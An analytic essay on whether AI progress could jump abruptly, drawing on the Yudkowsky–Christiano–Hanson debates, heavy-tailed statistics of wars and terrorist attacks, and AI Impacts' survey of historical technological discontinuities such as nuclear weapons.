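Katja Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) separates two facts that people often confuse, which are that nuclear chain reactions have a threshold and that nuclear weapons were far ahead of all earlier explosives. The threshold explains why a pile of uranium goes quickly from inert to extremely reactive. It does not explain the jump in weapons, since older explosives also relied on chain reactions. The jump came from replacing chemical energy with nuclear energy. These two natural sources have very different characteristic scales, with nothing in between, and Grace saw no obvious equivalent in AI.

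The dates don't fit an explanation she considered, that the threshold might still be responsible because it ruled out the weak nuclear bombs that could have filled the gap. Nobody knew that concentrating fissile uranium was important until physicists discovered fission in 1938, and the first nuclear detonation followed less than seven years later. Even if bombs had grown stronger gradually over those years, they would have made about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

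Grace's reply is convincing about weapons. Someone who remembers only that AI is "like nuclear weapons" and that the weapons arrived abruptly has no good reason to conclude that AI will too. The reply weakens Yudkowsky's argument less, because he was using the pile as a model of self-improvement. But it means he can't also count the bomb's lead over TNT as evidence for the threshold unless he shows that AI draws on something as different from earlier software as nuclear energy is from chemical energy.

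In a continuation of the 2021 debate, the AI researcher Rohin Shah made this the main question. If one technology in twenty had made a jump like that of nuclear weapons, he would start with a 5 per cent chance that AI would do the same. He would give a much higher chance for a bomb once he learned that it relied on entirely new physics, but he knew of nothing comparable about AI and saw no reason to think that brains and neural networks are different kinds of thing. Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger answered that general intelligence had already enabled one species, humans, to take over the world. In his view, someone who relies on the record of all technologies despite this is like a customer in a bookshop who worries that most shops don't sell books.

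Bensinger's comparison works if AI developers are building something that resembles human intelligence in the ways that mattered, but Shah doubted that they are. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, added that history can be informative even if the physics of bombs has nothing to do with minds. If great leaps of insight are rare in every field, developers are more likely to reach AGI by a path that doesn't need one.

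Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts started a related dispute in 2022. He had noticed that the first version of an important invention is almost always terrible, and the atomic bomb was his clearest exception. He thought this was because the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, had to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce materials. Without this pressure, they would probably first have built a test device that was useless as a weapon.

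A commenter thought that Korzekwa was explaining away a fact of physics. The commenter argued that getting the fissile material was the hardest part, that a weaker test bomb was neither practical nor desirable, and that designers later had to work hard to bring yields down. Korzekwa answered that a cruder device would have been larger and heavier, not weaker. The commenter then pointed to Little Boy, the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, which was inefficient and had hardly any moving parts but was still far more powerful than any conventional bomb. Korzekwa replied that it also contained something like a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, which was a strong reason not to proceed by trial and error. The first laser was about as simple, and its physical advantage over other lights was at least as great, but it wasn't very useful, which its inventor could accept because another attempt would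 cost little.

Korzekwa and the commenter were partly explaining different things. The commenter was right that physicists could have learned from atomic masses, but not from the trend in explosives, that nuclear fuel holds about a million times more energy than the same weight of chemical explosive. This accounts for the size of the advantage. Korzekwa was explaining why the first device was already usable, and his explanation seems reasonable. AI developers can usually try out small systems cheaply, so in this respect AI looks more like the laser. Even so, Korzekwa thought that the way nuclear weapons developed should make people more worried about AGI.

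### The Wright flyer and AlphaGo

In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky added more recent precedents. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their 1903 aeroplane weren't machines that flew a bit more slowly. AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, contained little that was new in AI but still broke the trend in Go. He also asked where to find the earlier company that had 95 per cent of the ideas behind Amazon and a tenth of its market value.

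Christiano thought both technical cases were typical of small fields. Aeroplanes had to become much better than the first one before they were important, and by then an industry was developing them. Individual programmers had written most Go programs until DeepMind put a large team on the problem, and he guessed that this had brought progress forward by only a few years. He expected companies to be spending hundreds of billions of dollars or more by the time AI could transform the world, which would make it very hard for one project to get far ahead of the others.

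Yudkowsky replied that the size of a field depends on where one draws its boundary. The Wright brothers accounted for a tiny part of all spending on ways to travel, and the first atomic pile for a tiny part of military research. Companies were investing billions in better software when about 15 people at DeepMind built AlphaGo. Even if investors put a trillion dollars into AI, the decisive system could still be an odd prototype from outside the mainstream.

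He is right about the boundary, and Christiano's rule is not much use until someone specifies which field to measure. But the precedents don't all support the same conclusion. The Wright brothers' aeroplane did something new but had almost no immediate effect on the world, and AlphaGo mattered mainly to people interested in Go or AI. Of these cases, only the atomic bomb was both a large technical jump and immediately decisive, and it took a vast government programme. The list has no clear case of a small team whose first working prototype changed the world straight away.

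### Finding a smooth metric afterwards

Yudkowsky predicted that whatever happens, someone will find earlier AI systems that resembled the decisive one and declare that it was not unprecedented. One critic of Christiano made the same charge about AlphaGo, arguing that its playing strength might well look continuous on a graph that covered only DeepMind's office and only four of the 54 years of research on computer Go, but that everybody outside saw a jump. The commenter who argued with Korzekwa imagined an economics blogger who, after a sudden take-off, plots each version of the self-improving AI and reports that no version was much better than the last.

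The charge is fair when people choose the metric after seeing the result. It is weaker when the metric already existed, as with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Matthew Barnett, who writes forecasting questions about AI, plotted GPT-3's performance on an established test of how well models predict text and found it only a year or two ahead of trend. The essayist Gwern Branwen objected that hardly anybody cares about that score. People were surprised that GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples, and he challenged Barnett to name anyone who had used the score to predict when this ability would appear.

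So Barnett had a real trend but no way to translate it into the abilities that mattered. A forecaster who wants credit for a smooth metric has to name it in advance and say what its future values will mean. Christiano's favourite measure, the money people pay for AI, partly meets this requirement because it reflects what customers find useful. Yudkowsky thought it would miss the important change, because regulation and slow adoption could keep revenue low until a dangerous system already existed.

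### Choosing precedents before knowing the answer

The same suspicion applies to Yudkowsky's own list. It leaves out batteries, solar panels and microscopes, which Christiano pointed out improve unremarkably year after year. Yudkowsky said the history of technology as he knew it was usually about somebody who departed from the popular path, but he allowed that this might reflect "a selective focus of history on the more interesting cases".

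Some of Yudkowsky's examples were also weak. He argued that Steve Jobs had searched for a successor even 90 per cent as good as himself and failed, which suggested that few people come close to an exceptional mind and that few AI projects might come close to a leading one. When Ngo asked for a source, Yudkowsky said he was remembering a conversation. Ngo also observed that Apple's share price looked very healthy. Yudkowsky asked what rule let his opponents expect smoothness from technologies but not from people. But he needed a rule too, because without one it is unclear why a chief executive should be evidence about AI.

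One safeguard is to define the mechanism first and then collect every case that has it, including the failures. If the mechanism is a product that helps people make better versions of itself, the class includes Engelbart's software and machine tools as well as uranium piles. Most cases in the class did not lead to explosive growth, so Yudkowsky would have to name a further feature that separates AI from those cases. He suggests that an AI could copy itself, read its own code and experiment on the copies, which humans can't do. This difference is real, and people could test how much it helps AI systems improve. But almost no past cases share it, so the forecast would rest on the causal argument, with very little support from precedent.

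The other safeguard is to predict events before they happen. Christiano offered to bet on almost any question about technology, and complained that Yudkowsky claimed surprising events as support without having forecast them. Christiano expected the annual income of Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming assistant, to start below $10 million and then roughly double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two, so neither outcome would be much evidence for his view.

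Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one clear disagreement, over whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16 per cent chance, while Christiano started at 4 per cent and later went up to 8. In July 2025, both OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores. Using Christiano's later figure, the result favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, which is modest evidence. The result is also better evidence of how fast progress is than of how smooth it is, since steady but very fast progress would also have produced a gold medal.

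## The view that a few huge events dominate the record

Hanson and AI Impacts treat a large jump as a rare exception, while Yudkowsky treats it as a guide to what the next one will be like. People who study wars and disasters often take a third view. In their records, a few huge events account for much of the total harm, yet the same process seems to produce events of every size. A forecaster with such a record should keep the largest event in the same class as the others, rather than drop it as an anomaly or give it a class of its own, because it provides much of the information about how large the next event could be.

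A record has a heavy tail when very large events are common enough to dominate its totals and averages. Human height has no heavy tail, so adding the tallest person in the world to a crowd of a thousand would raise the average height by only about a millimetre. War deaths have a heavy tail. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) covers the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, with battle deaths ranging from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16,634,907 in the Second World War. That war alone contributes about 175,000 deaths to the average for the list.

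### The tail exponent

Statisticians often describe a heavy tail with a Pareto distribution, or power law. For events above some threshold,

chance that an event exceeds size x = (threshold ÷ x)ᵃ

The tail exponent a controls how quickly events become rarer as they get larger, and a lower exponent means a heavier tail. If a is 1.5, events ten times as large are about 32 times as rare. If a is 1, they are only ten times as rare. The usual estimate is

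a = number of events ÷ sum of ln(size ÷ threshold)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the sum covers every event above the threshold.

Suppose a forecaster has 20 events and their logarithms add up to 13.3, so that a is 1.5. Then an event 1,000 times the threshold occurs. Its logarithm is 6.9, about as much as ten of the earlier events combined. The new estimate of a is 21 ÷ 20.2, or about 1.04. The estimated chance that an event exceeds that size rises from about 1 in 32,000 to about 1 in 1,300.

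A change in the exponent affects much more than this one probability:

| Tail exponent | Average size, in multiples of the threshold | Share of the total from the largest 1% of events | Chance of exceeding 1,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 5% | 1 in 1 billion |
| 2 | 2 | 10% | 1 in 1 million |
| 1.5 | 3 | 22% | 1 in 32,000 |
| 1.04 | 26 | 84% | 1 in 1,300 |

If the exponent is 1 or less, the formula gives an infinite average. The average of the recorded events therefore never stabilizes, because an event big enough to raise it again eventually occurs.

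One event can have this much influence partly because 20 events are too few to estimate the exponent precisely. The standard error is roughly a ÷ √n, where n is the number of events, or 0.34 here. So even before the big event, the forecaster could not have ruled out an exponent of 1.2, which puts the chance of an event that large at about 1 in 4,000. Anyone who used only the best estimate of 1.5 was too confident that nothing so large would happen.

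Including the new event in the fit also makes it look less strange. With the old exponent, the chance that any of 21 events would be so large was about 1 in 1,500, but with the new exponent it is about 1 in 60. A forecaster should therefore leave an event out of the fit when testing whether it is an outlier, but should normally include it when forecasting the next event.

### Were the 11 September attacks an outlier?

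Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, followed this procedure with a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people in New York, while the next largest attack in the database killed about 500. Clauset and Woodard removed the 2001 attacks and fitted a power law to the remaining attacks with at least ten deaths. The tail exponent was 1.4. (They give it as 2.4, because they use the exponent of the probability density, which is always one higher.)

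A simple version of their calculation uses an exponent of 1.4. The chance that an attack with at least ten deaths kills 2,749 or more is then (10 ÷ 2,749)¹·⁴, or about 1 in 2,600. There were 994 attacks with at least ten deaths over the forty years, so the expected number that kill 2,749 or more is 0.38. The chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻⁰·³⁸, or 32 per cent.

To allow for uncertainty about the exponent, Clauset and Woodard drew 10,000 random samples from their data and refitted the curve to each. The average chance was 30 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 20 to 41. When they also re-estimated the threshold for each sample, they got 35 per cent and a much wider interval, from 18 to 67. Two other heavy-tailed curves, which the data could not distinguish from the power law, gave 19 and 11 per cent. All of these estimates are far above the 1 per cent cut-off they suggested, so they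 concluded that the attacks were not an outlier.

They also checked that their method could recognise an outlier by planting an event with a true probability of 0.1 per cent in artificial data. The method estimated that probability correctly when the data contained a few hundred events, but it could greatly overestimate it when there were very few. This is a serious limitation for anyone with only a handful of past jumps to compare.

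The 2001 attack also had little influence on the curve because there were so many smaller attacks, which already indicated that something like it could happen. Adding it back to the 994 others lowers the exponent by only about 0.01 and raises the estimated chance of another attack that large by about 5 per cent.

For their forecast of 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard put the 2001 attacks back in the data. Their three curves gave a 19 to 46 per cent chance of at least one more attack as deadly, assuming about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, as in 2007. The chance was 4 to 12 per cent with 400 attacks a year and 64 to 94 per cent with 10,000, so the number of attacks mattered more than the choice of curve. Similarly, a field that produces ten times as many inventions, with the same distribution of sizes, should expect ten times as many huge ones.

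The calculation treats all attacks as independent draws from one distribution. Paddock (2013) reports in *Editorial* that other statisticians questioned that assumption. The estimate also depends on the choice of class. Clauset and Woodard put the chance of an attack of this size with "other or unknown" weapons at about 6 per cent, with an interval starting at zero. In *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013), a commentator pointed out that the 2001 attacks look more like an outlier if they belong in that category. For rich countries, the estimate was 3 per cent when the curve was fitted mostly to small attacks and 22 per cent when it was fitted only to attacks that killed at least ten people.

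Some of the drop is automatic, because a large attack with one type of weapon must be less likely than a large attack with any weapon.

### Two thousand years of wars

The tail is even heavier for wars. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) collected 565 conflicts from the last two thousand years that each killed more than 3,000 soldiers and civilians. For the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths, they found a tail exponent of about 0.67. Taken literally, this implies an infinite average death toll.

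That is impossible, since a war can't kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale so that the world's population, 7.2 billion at the time, moved to infinity while smaller numbers hardly changed. They fitted the tail on the stretched scale and converted the result back to deaths. They also adjusted past wars for population growth. After these changes, the average toll of conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths was 17.7 million in the historical record but 36.9 million under the fitted curve. The average of a heavy-tailed record is usually too low, because most of the worst events the process can produce have not happened yet.

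Historians' figures for old wars are often little more than guesses. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China supposedly killed 13 million people, but the true number could be a tenth of that. To test how much such errors matter, Cirillo and Taleb made 100,000 copies of their data, each with up to a tenth of the large conflicts removed at random. In over 99 per cent of the copies, the average was still infinite on the literal reading. The exceptions came when the removed conflicts were mostly very large ones, such as the world wars, so anyone who drops the largest wars as anomalies removes the cases that show how dangerous war can be.

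Cirillo and Taleb used the same data to argue against the claim that war has declined since 1945. Conflicts with more than 5 million deaths came on average 93 years apart, so sixty years without one is weak evidence of a decline. If such conflicts happen at random at that rate, the chance of a sixty-year gap is about 52 per cent. But few wars could kill 5 million people when the world's population was much smaller. When Cirillo and Taleb adjusted for population, the average interval fell to 35 years, which lowers the chance of a sixty-year gap to about 18 per cent. With that adjustment, the gap suggests a decline much more strongly, though it still isn't decisive.

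### Did wars become smaller?

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) examined the narrower list of 95 interstate wars and concluded that the likelihood of a large one had not changed in 200 years. Wars on that list began every 1.91 years on average, and a process with heavy tails can produce long quiet stretches by chance. He estimated in Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* that the relative peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before the sizes and dates of wars alone could show that something had changed. He thought researchers might need less time if they also had information about who fought and why.

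In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020) tested wars between states for a change point, a date after which their sizes follow a different distribution. For each possible date, they fitted one curve to the wars before it and another to the wars after it. The two curves together fitted best at 1950, the start of the Korean War. The death toll that three-quarters of wars stay below was significantly lower after that date than before it. Nygård told the University of Oslo's magazine Apollon that wars after the Korean War had killed a quarter as many people as earlier ones.

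This method always finds a best date, even if nothing has changed. In her doctoral thesis, *Wars and Whales*, Cunen (2018) therefore advises researchers always to estimate the size of the change as well. The date is quite uncertain. An earlier analysis by Cunen's group pointed to 1965, according to PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, and Hjort told Apollon that it could also have been 1945. In *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020) used other methods designed for heavy tails and found changes in the early to mid-nineteenth century. Cunen described her group's result as tentative and mainly a source of hypotheses.

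Clauset and the Oslo group disagree about whether the world has become more peaceful, but their statistical results are compatible. The Oslo group used wars of all sizes. There are dozens of medium-sized wars, so a change in them can show up within a few decades. A change in the chance of another world war is much harder to detect because there have been only two. AI forecasters could likewise notice within a few years that ordinary improvements had become larger and still know very little about whether an enormous jump had become more likely.

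### Dragon kings

Didier Sornette of ETH Zürich argues that some extreme events form a class of their own. He calls them dragon kings, because a king can be far richer than the distribution of his subjects' wealth would suggest, and a dragon is unlike any ordinary animal. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) presents evidence from six kinds of system in which a power law fits most events but underestimates the largest. Sornette attributes their extra size to mechanisms such as positive feedback, where growth causes further growth.

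He introduced the idea in opposition to Taleb's "black swans", extreme events that arrive without warning. *Prediction* (2010) explains that if a huge event differs from small ones only in size, there is nothing to watch for beforehand. A dragon king, by contrast, develops through its own process, which people might be able to observe as it builds. If AI systems began to improve themselves in the way Yudkowsky describes, the result might be a dragon king. Researchers could then learn more by measuring how much each improvement contributes to the next than by collecting data on past inventions.

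To test for a dragon king, one can fit the tail without the suspected event and calculate the chance of something so large, as Clauset and Woodard did. Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, developed a test that compares the whole observed tail with a power law, and applied it to natural disasters, financial crashes and spikes in electricity prices. A rougher check needs only the two largest events and the exponent. Under a power law,

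chance that the largest event is at least r times the second largest = (1 ÷ r)ᵃ

The 2001 attacks killed 5.5 times as many people as the next largest attack. With an exponent of 1.4, a gap at least that wide has a chance of about 9 per cent, which is unusual but hardly evidence of a separate mechanism. The chance would fall below 1 per cent only if the attacks had killed about 27 times as many people as the next largest. Heavy tails naturally produce records far larger than the previous ones, so people who are used to thin tails will mistake such events for dragon kings far too often.

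The check can also miss real dragon kings. If a record contains two of similar size, the gap between them will look ordinary. An event that fails the test may only show that the power law was the wrong curve. To establish that it was a dragon king, researchers would also need evidence of the mechanism, for instance that feedback was present in the largest events and absent from the small ones. In *Dragon-kings*, Sornette and Ouillon (2012) were pleased with the progress on such tests but called the subject "a very delicate and difficult field", partly because data are scarce.

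### Hanson on lumpy innovation

Hanson applied the heavy-tail view to AI on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky had pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that used nothing people had learned about the game and still played better than its predecessors. Hanson replied that one terrorist attack like those of 2001, or one big earthquake, shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how the sizes of such events are distributed. He said the same of one big gain in AI, although he thought two in a row would be stronger evidence.

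This is right if there are many past cases to compare. The 2001 attacks barely changed a curve fitted to almost a thousand others, but in the example with 20 events, adding one more made the estimated chance of another that large about 24 times as high. AlphaGo Zero is one of thousands of advances in computer science, but one of only a few AI systems that had attracted this much attention. How much Hanson should have changed his mind therefore depends on which of these groups he was counting.

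The tail exponent makes Hanson's argument about "lumpy" progress (progress concentrated in a few large advances) more precise. Among 1,000 advances with an exponent of 1.5, the largest would typically be about 100 times the threshold and make up about 3 per cent of all progress. A team that found it would gain a useful lead but not a decisive one. With the exponent of 0.67 that Cirillo and Taleb found for wars, the largest would typically make up about a third of the total. Hanson's view is therefore compatible with even a fairly heavy tail, while Yudkowsky's requires an extremely heavy one or a dragon king.

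Hanson proposed using citations, the number of times other papers refer to a paper, to measure how lumpy AI research is. A review in *Science* had found that when each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year, the distribution is nearly the same in most fields. Hanson reasoned that bigger advances attract more citations, so an unusually lumpy field should have an unusually unequal distribution. He had not yet checked the data for machine learning, but he expected recent work in the field to follow the usual pattern and said a clear difference could change his mind.

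Hanson soon added that his opponents could argue that citations depend only on an advance's rank within its field. The best paper of the year would then get about the same multiple of the average whether it was slightly better than the second best or a hundred times better, and the curve would look the same in smooth and lumpy fields. Hanson thought this unlikely and wanted clear evidence that lumpiness varies between fields. He also suggested that the value of patents might be a more direct measure.

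Another reason to doubt that the common curve reflects the sizes of advances is that, according to the review, papers with many citations are more likely to attract new ones. If this happens in every field, popularity could produce similar inequality in citations everywhere, whatever the underlying advances were like.

One reader of Overcoming Bias suspected that the curve is so consistent because nearly all citations come from universities. Companies have good reasons to keep their most valuable results secret, and the reader gave algorithmic trading as an example. This is a serious problem for forecasting AI progress, because a team hoping to leap ahead of its competitors would be especially unlikely to publish its methods.

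Citations also measure how useful a paper is to other researchers, which may be quite different from how much it adds to what machines can do. Another reader described the first nuclear bomb as the product of many small improvements, none of which gave a working bomb by itself, but which together took the yield from zero to 22 kilotons. The physics papers behind it could have had an ordinary distribution of citations. Even if machine learning passed Hanson's test, that would show that research advances come in the usual range of sizes, but a series of ordinary advances could still add up to a sudden jump in capability.

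## How often technologies and weapons have jumped

All the views described so far depend on how often technologies have jumped. Hanson's argument requires a low rate, Yudkowsky has to explain why AI should depart from it, and fitting a heavy-tailed distribution also requires data on the sizes of the jumps. AI Impacts' survey, carried out between 2015 and 2020, is the fullest attempt to measure the rate.

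### How AI Impacts chose and measured its cases

The researchers first collected examples by posting questions on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty for good suggestions, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. This produced about ninety suggestions, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Some were single inventions, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and others were trends, such as the height of buildings. The researchers never finished examining around fifty of the suggested trends.

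They then had to find something to measure. If somebody had told them that fishing hooks became much stronger in 1997, they might have looked for figures on the strength of hooks, their yearly cost, or the number of fish a single hook could catch. Their choice depended largely on which figures they could find. They left out measures constructed to contain a jump and measures nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

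The researchers calculated sizes with the formula given earlier. The difficult part is choosing the earlier yearly rate, for which they used the average rate between the latest point and whichever earlier point seemed to begin the current trend. They assumed a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data clearly had another shape, and leaned towards the exponential when in doubt. They kept the old trend after one discontinuity but started a new, faster one after two in a row.

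To see the effect of this rule, suppose that a measure had climbed from 400 to 600 over the previous hundred years, and that it now gains 200 every five years:

| New record | Earlier rate used for comparison | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 2 a year | 95 years |
| 1,000 | 3.8 a year | 47.5 years |
| 1,200 | 40 a year | none |

The second jump counts for half as much as the first because the first has already raised the long-run average. The third doesn't count, since the researchers now measure from 600 and expect 40 a year. A lasting change in the rate of progress therefore adds only two discontinuities to the survey, even if the fast progress lasts a century.

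It is reasonable to wait for a second surprise when the first might be a fluke. But the AI Impacts researchers chose trends by judging which fitted, and a stricter or looser rule would have changed the number of jumps they counted.

### The results

Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) reports results for 37 trends, although her own summary and the project's tables count 38. Ten events produced a large and robust discontinuity in at least one trend. They were the Pyramid of Djoser, the ship *Great Eastern*, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile, and a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than earlier materials. Five more events caused robust discontinuities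 of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 were at least ten years ahead of the researchers' best guess, but the earlier trends were too unclear for this to be very surprising.

In AI Impacts' tables, 20 of the 38 trends had a discontinuity of some kind, and 12 of the 38 (32 per cent) had a large, robust one. Only two trends had more than one large, robust discontinuity. These discontinuities made up about 1.4 per cent of new data points but accounted for an average of 14 per cent of a trend's total progress.

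The average trend had about 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year. If AI capability were a typical trend in the survey, the chance of such a discontinuity in any given decade would be about 1 per cent. Across a hundred unrelated trends, we should expect about one every ten years.

This yearly figure is an average of the rates for each trend, so a short trend counts as much as a long one. If one trend has a single jump in 100 years and another has none in 10,000, the average of their rates is 0.005 a year, or one jump every 200 years. Adding up the years first gives a rate of one jump in 10,100 years. Both calculations are valid, but recent, well-documented trends have a lot of influence on the survey's figure.

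All these numbers come from a search for jumps, so the 32 per cent can at best indicate an upper limit for an arbitrary trend, according to Grace. The limit is not a firm one, because the researchers needed at least two earlier data points to measure a discontinuity and may have missed jumps in poorly documented technologies. They also found several jumps where they hadn't been looking. Grace came to think that discontinuities were more common than she had first believed, though still not very common.

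### Which measures jumped

The survey included 16 "product features", such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, which are desirable but not the whole point of the product. These averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 measures. For large discontinuities, the averages were 2 and 0.3. None of the six measures of a product's overall performance had a large discontinuity. Four of the ten large, robust events came from a single topic, the speed at which people, messages or weapons could cross the Atlantic.

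Grace warns that people may find it easier to spot jumps in product features. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from Christiano's argument about competition. A shipbuilder can make one enormous ship by sacrificing speed, cost or convenience, but it is much harder to make a ship that is suddenly better overall.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the survey to support the claim that large jumps are rare in fields where people are trying hard to improve one measure. It argues that researchers in such a field divide the work into many smaller parts, so a breakthrough on one part adds little to overall progress. If every part is necessary, the others remain bottlenecks, and if the parts can replace each other, the breakthrough is only one of many contributions.

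This is plausible, but the survey is only weak evidence for it. If 39 per cent of all performance measures had a large jump at some point in their history, a sample of six would still contain none about 5 per cent of the time. Grace listed the effect of effort among the questions that remained open.

Two of the trends concerned AI. The ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 had no discontinuity of ten years or more. Neither did image recognition accuracy when AlexNet, the neural network that helped to start the deep learning boom, entered the main competition, though there were only two previous years of competition data. One chess program in 2008 was four years ahead of the trend, which was smooth enough that the program stands out on the graph. Four years is a long time in a field that changes this quickly, but the survey's smallest category was ten years. The *International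 AI Safety Report* (2025) described later statistical work on AI tests as suggesting that sudden large improvements were unlikely, but called the evidence highly limited.

### What followed a jump

Fifteen of the survey's 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in the rate of progress, and in fourteen of those fifteen, a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace concludes that further fast progress is much more likely after a discontinuity, though she calls this a quick observation that somebody should check.

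The highest temperature at which any known material could conduct electricity without resistance had been rising by about 0.41 degrees a year. In 1986 physicists found a new kind of ceramic superconductor that was 26 years ahead of trend, though not robustly so. The next year a related ceramic was 140 years ahead of trend, and the record then rose by about 5.7 degrees a year. Progress in the maximum intensity of light sources also sped up around the time of a very bright argon flash in 1943, from about half a per cent a year to an average of 90 per cent a year over the next 65 years.

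The height of the tallest human structure jumped with the Egyptian pyramids and then stalled. It had risen only from 5 to 13 metres over the seven thousand years before the Egyptians built the Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres. Within about a century they had reached 146.5 metres, and nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years. An Egyptian forecaster who switched to the new growth rate after two surprises would have been right for only a few decades.

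The figure of fourteen out of fifteen shows how often a change of rate comes with a discontinuity, but a forecaster who has just seen a discontinuity needs to know the reverse. Of the 20 trends with any discontinuity, 14 (70 per cent) had at least one that coincided with a sharp change of rate. But those 20 trends contained 88 discontinuities. If only one in each of the 14 trends coincided with a change of rate, the share of discontinuities that did so is just 16 per cent. The true share could be higher, but it can't be calculated from the published totals.

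Part of the link comes from the way AI Impacts measures discontinuities. If progress speeds up without any separate jump, the first record afterwards will still appear early, by

apparent discontinuity = years since the last record × (new rate ÷ old rate − 1)

Superconductors improved about fourteen times faster after 1987 than before. Compared with the old rate, a single year of steady progress at the new rate would therefore count as a discontinuity of about 13 years. A large change in the rate of progress will nearly always produce at least a moderate discontinuity, particularly when records are far apart.

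In a newer survey, *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) found a different pattern. They collected 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. For each of 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked the level that only the best 1 per cent of products reached, and counted any improvement of more than about 26 per cent as an advance. Nearly 78 per cent of the advances were over after one year. In the 73 cases with data for the next two years, the first year accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the three-year improvement on a logarithmic scale, compared with the third that steady growth would have produced.

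So a pause usually followed an advance in electronics. This doesn't contradict Grace, because most of these advances were far smaller than a century of progress, and a three-year window chosen to begin with a large gain will tend to make the first year look exceptional. Perhaps small jumps usually come from one-off improvements while very large ones come from new methods that engineers can keep developing, but neither survey tested this. M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to forecast advances across 204 capabilities. They found that forecasts using information about the range of products and the competition between manufacturers were no better than forecasts using only the history of the best products.

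### Four kinds of weapon

AI Impacts' military cases are especially relevant to take-off, because people worry that a sudden lead in AI would give someone a decisive advantage over everyone else. The results depend heavily on what the researchers measured:

| Advance | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons (1945) | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| Nuclear weapons (1945) | Explosive power per dollar | No clear jump |
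| Intercontinental missile (1957) | Speed across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Paris Gun (1918) | Altitude | 227 |
| Breech-loading rifles (1777) | Shots per minute | Probably none |

Over roughly a thousand years, chemical explosives went from about half the power of TNT per unit of weight to about twice its power. The nuclear bomb dropped on Nagasaki was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT on the same measure. If progress was exponential, power doubled every 500 years, and going from 2 to 4,500 times the power of TNT would take about eleven more doublings, or about 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses fuller data and gets about 7,000 years. If progress was linear, explosives gained only 0.0015 times the power of TNT each year, and the same improvement would take about 3 million years. The jump is enormous either way, but the linear estimate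 is several hundred times the exponential one.

Nuclear weapons, however, brought no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920, and ammonium nitrate with the same explosive energy cost about $5,600. An early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to produce, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole Manhattan Project is divided among the nine bombs built by 1946. The new weapons were therefore probably less cost-effective than the old ones. The comparison is rough because the prices of the older explosives cover only the material, while the nuclear price covers the whole bomb. AI Impacts also had too few earlier prices to fit a trend, which partly explains why it found no clear jump.

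Explosive power per dollar is also an imperfect measure of a weapon's value to an air force. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, points out that a nuclear weapon needs one aircraft while an equivalent load of ordinary bombs needs many, and that aircraft and crews cost much more than bombs. The essay *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* compares nuclear weapons with firebombing by cost per person killed. It roughly estimates that the two were comparable during the war, with the Manhattan Project included, and that nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper by 1950, so on this measure the big improvement came in the five years after the first bomb.

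Grace found that the history of the bomb did not fit one explanation for the similar costs in 1945, namely that progress is smooth on the measures people care about. Under that explanation, every possible project gets a little cheaper each year and people start each one when it is barely worth doing, so nothing is suddenly a bargain. But a few years before the bomb, even physicists generally thought it impossible, so no government had been waiting for the price to fall. As soon as officials took the idea seriously, they thought it worth a significant share of national income.

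The Paris Gun, a German weapon, shelled Paris from about 75 miles away. Its shells rose to 42,300 metres, which was 227 years ahead of trend according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020). The researchers knew of only one earlier military record, set by another German gun in 1914, and they could have missed others. But even if guns had improved steadily over the four years between the two records, each year would have brought more than fifty years of progress at the earlier rate.

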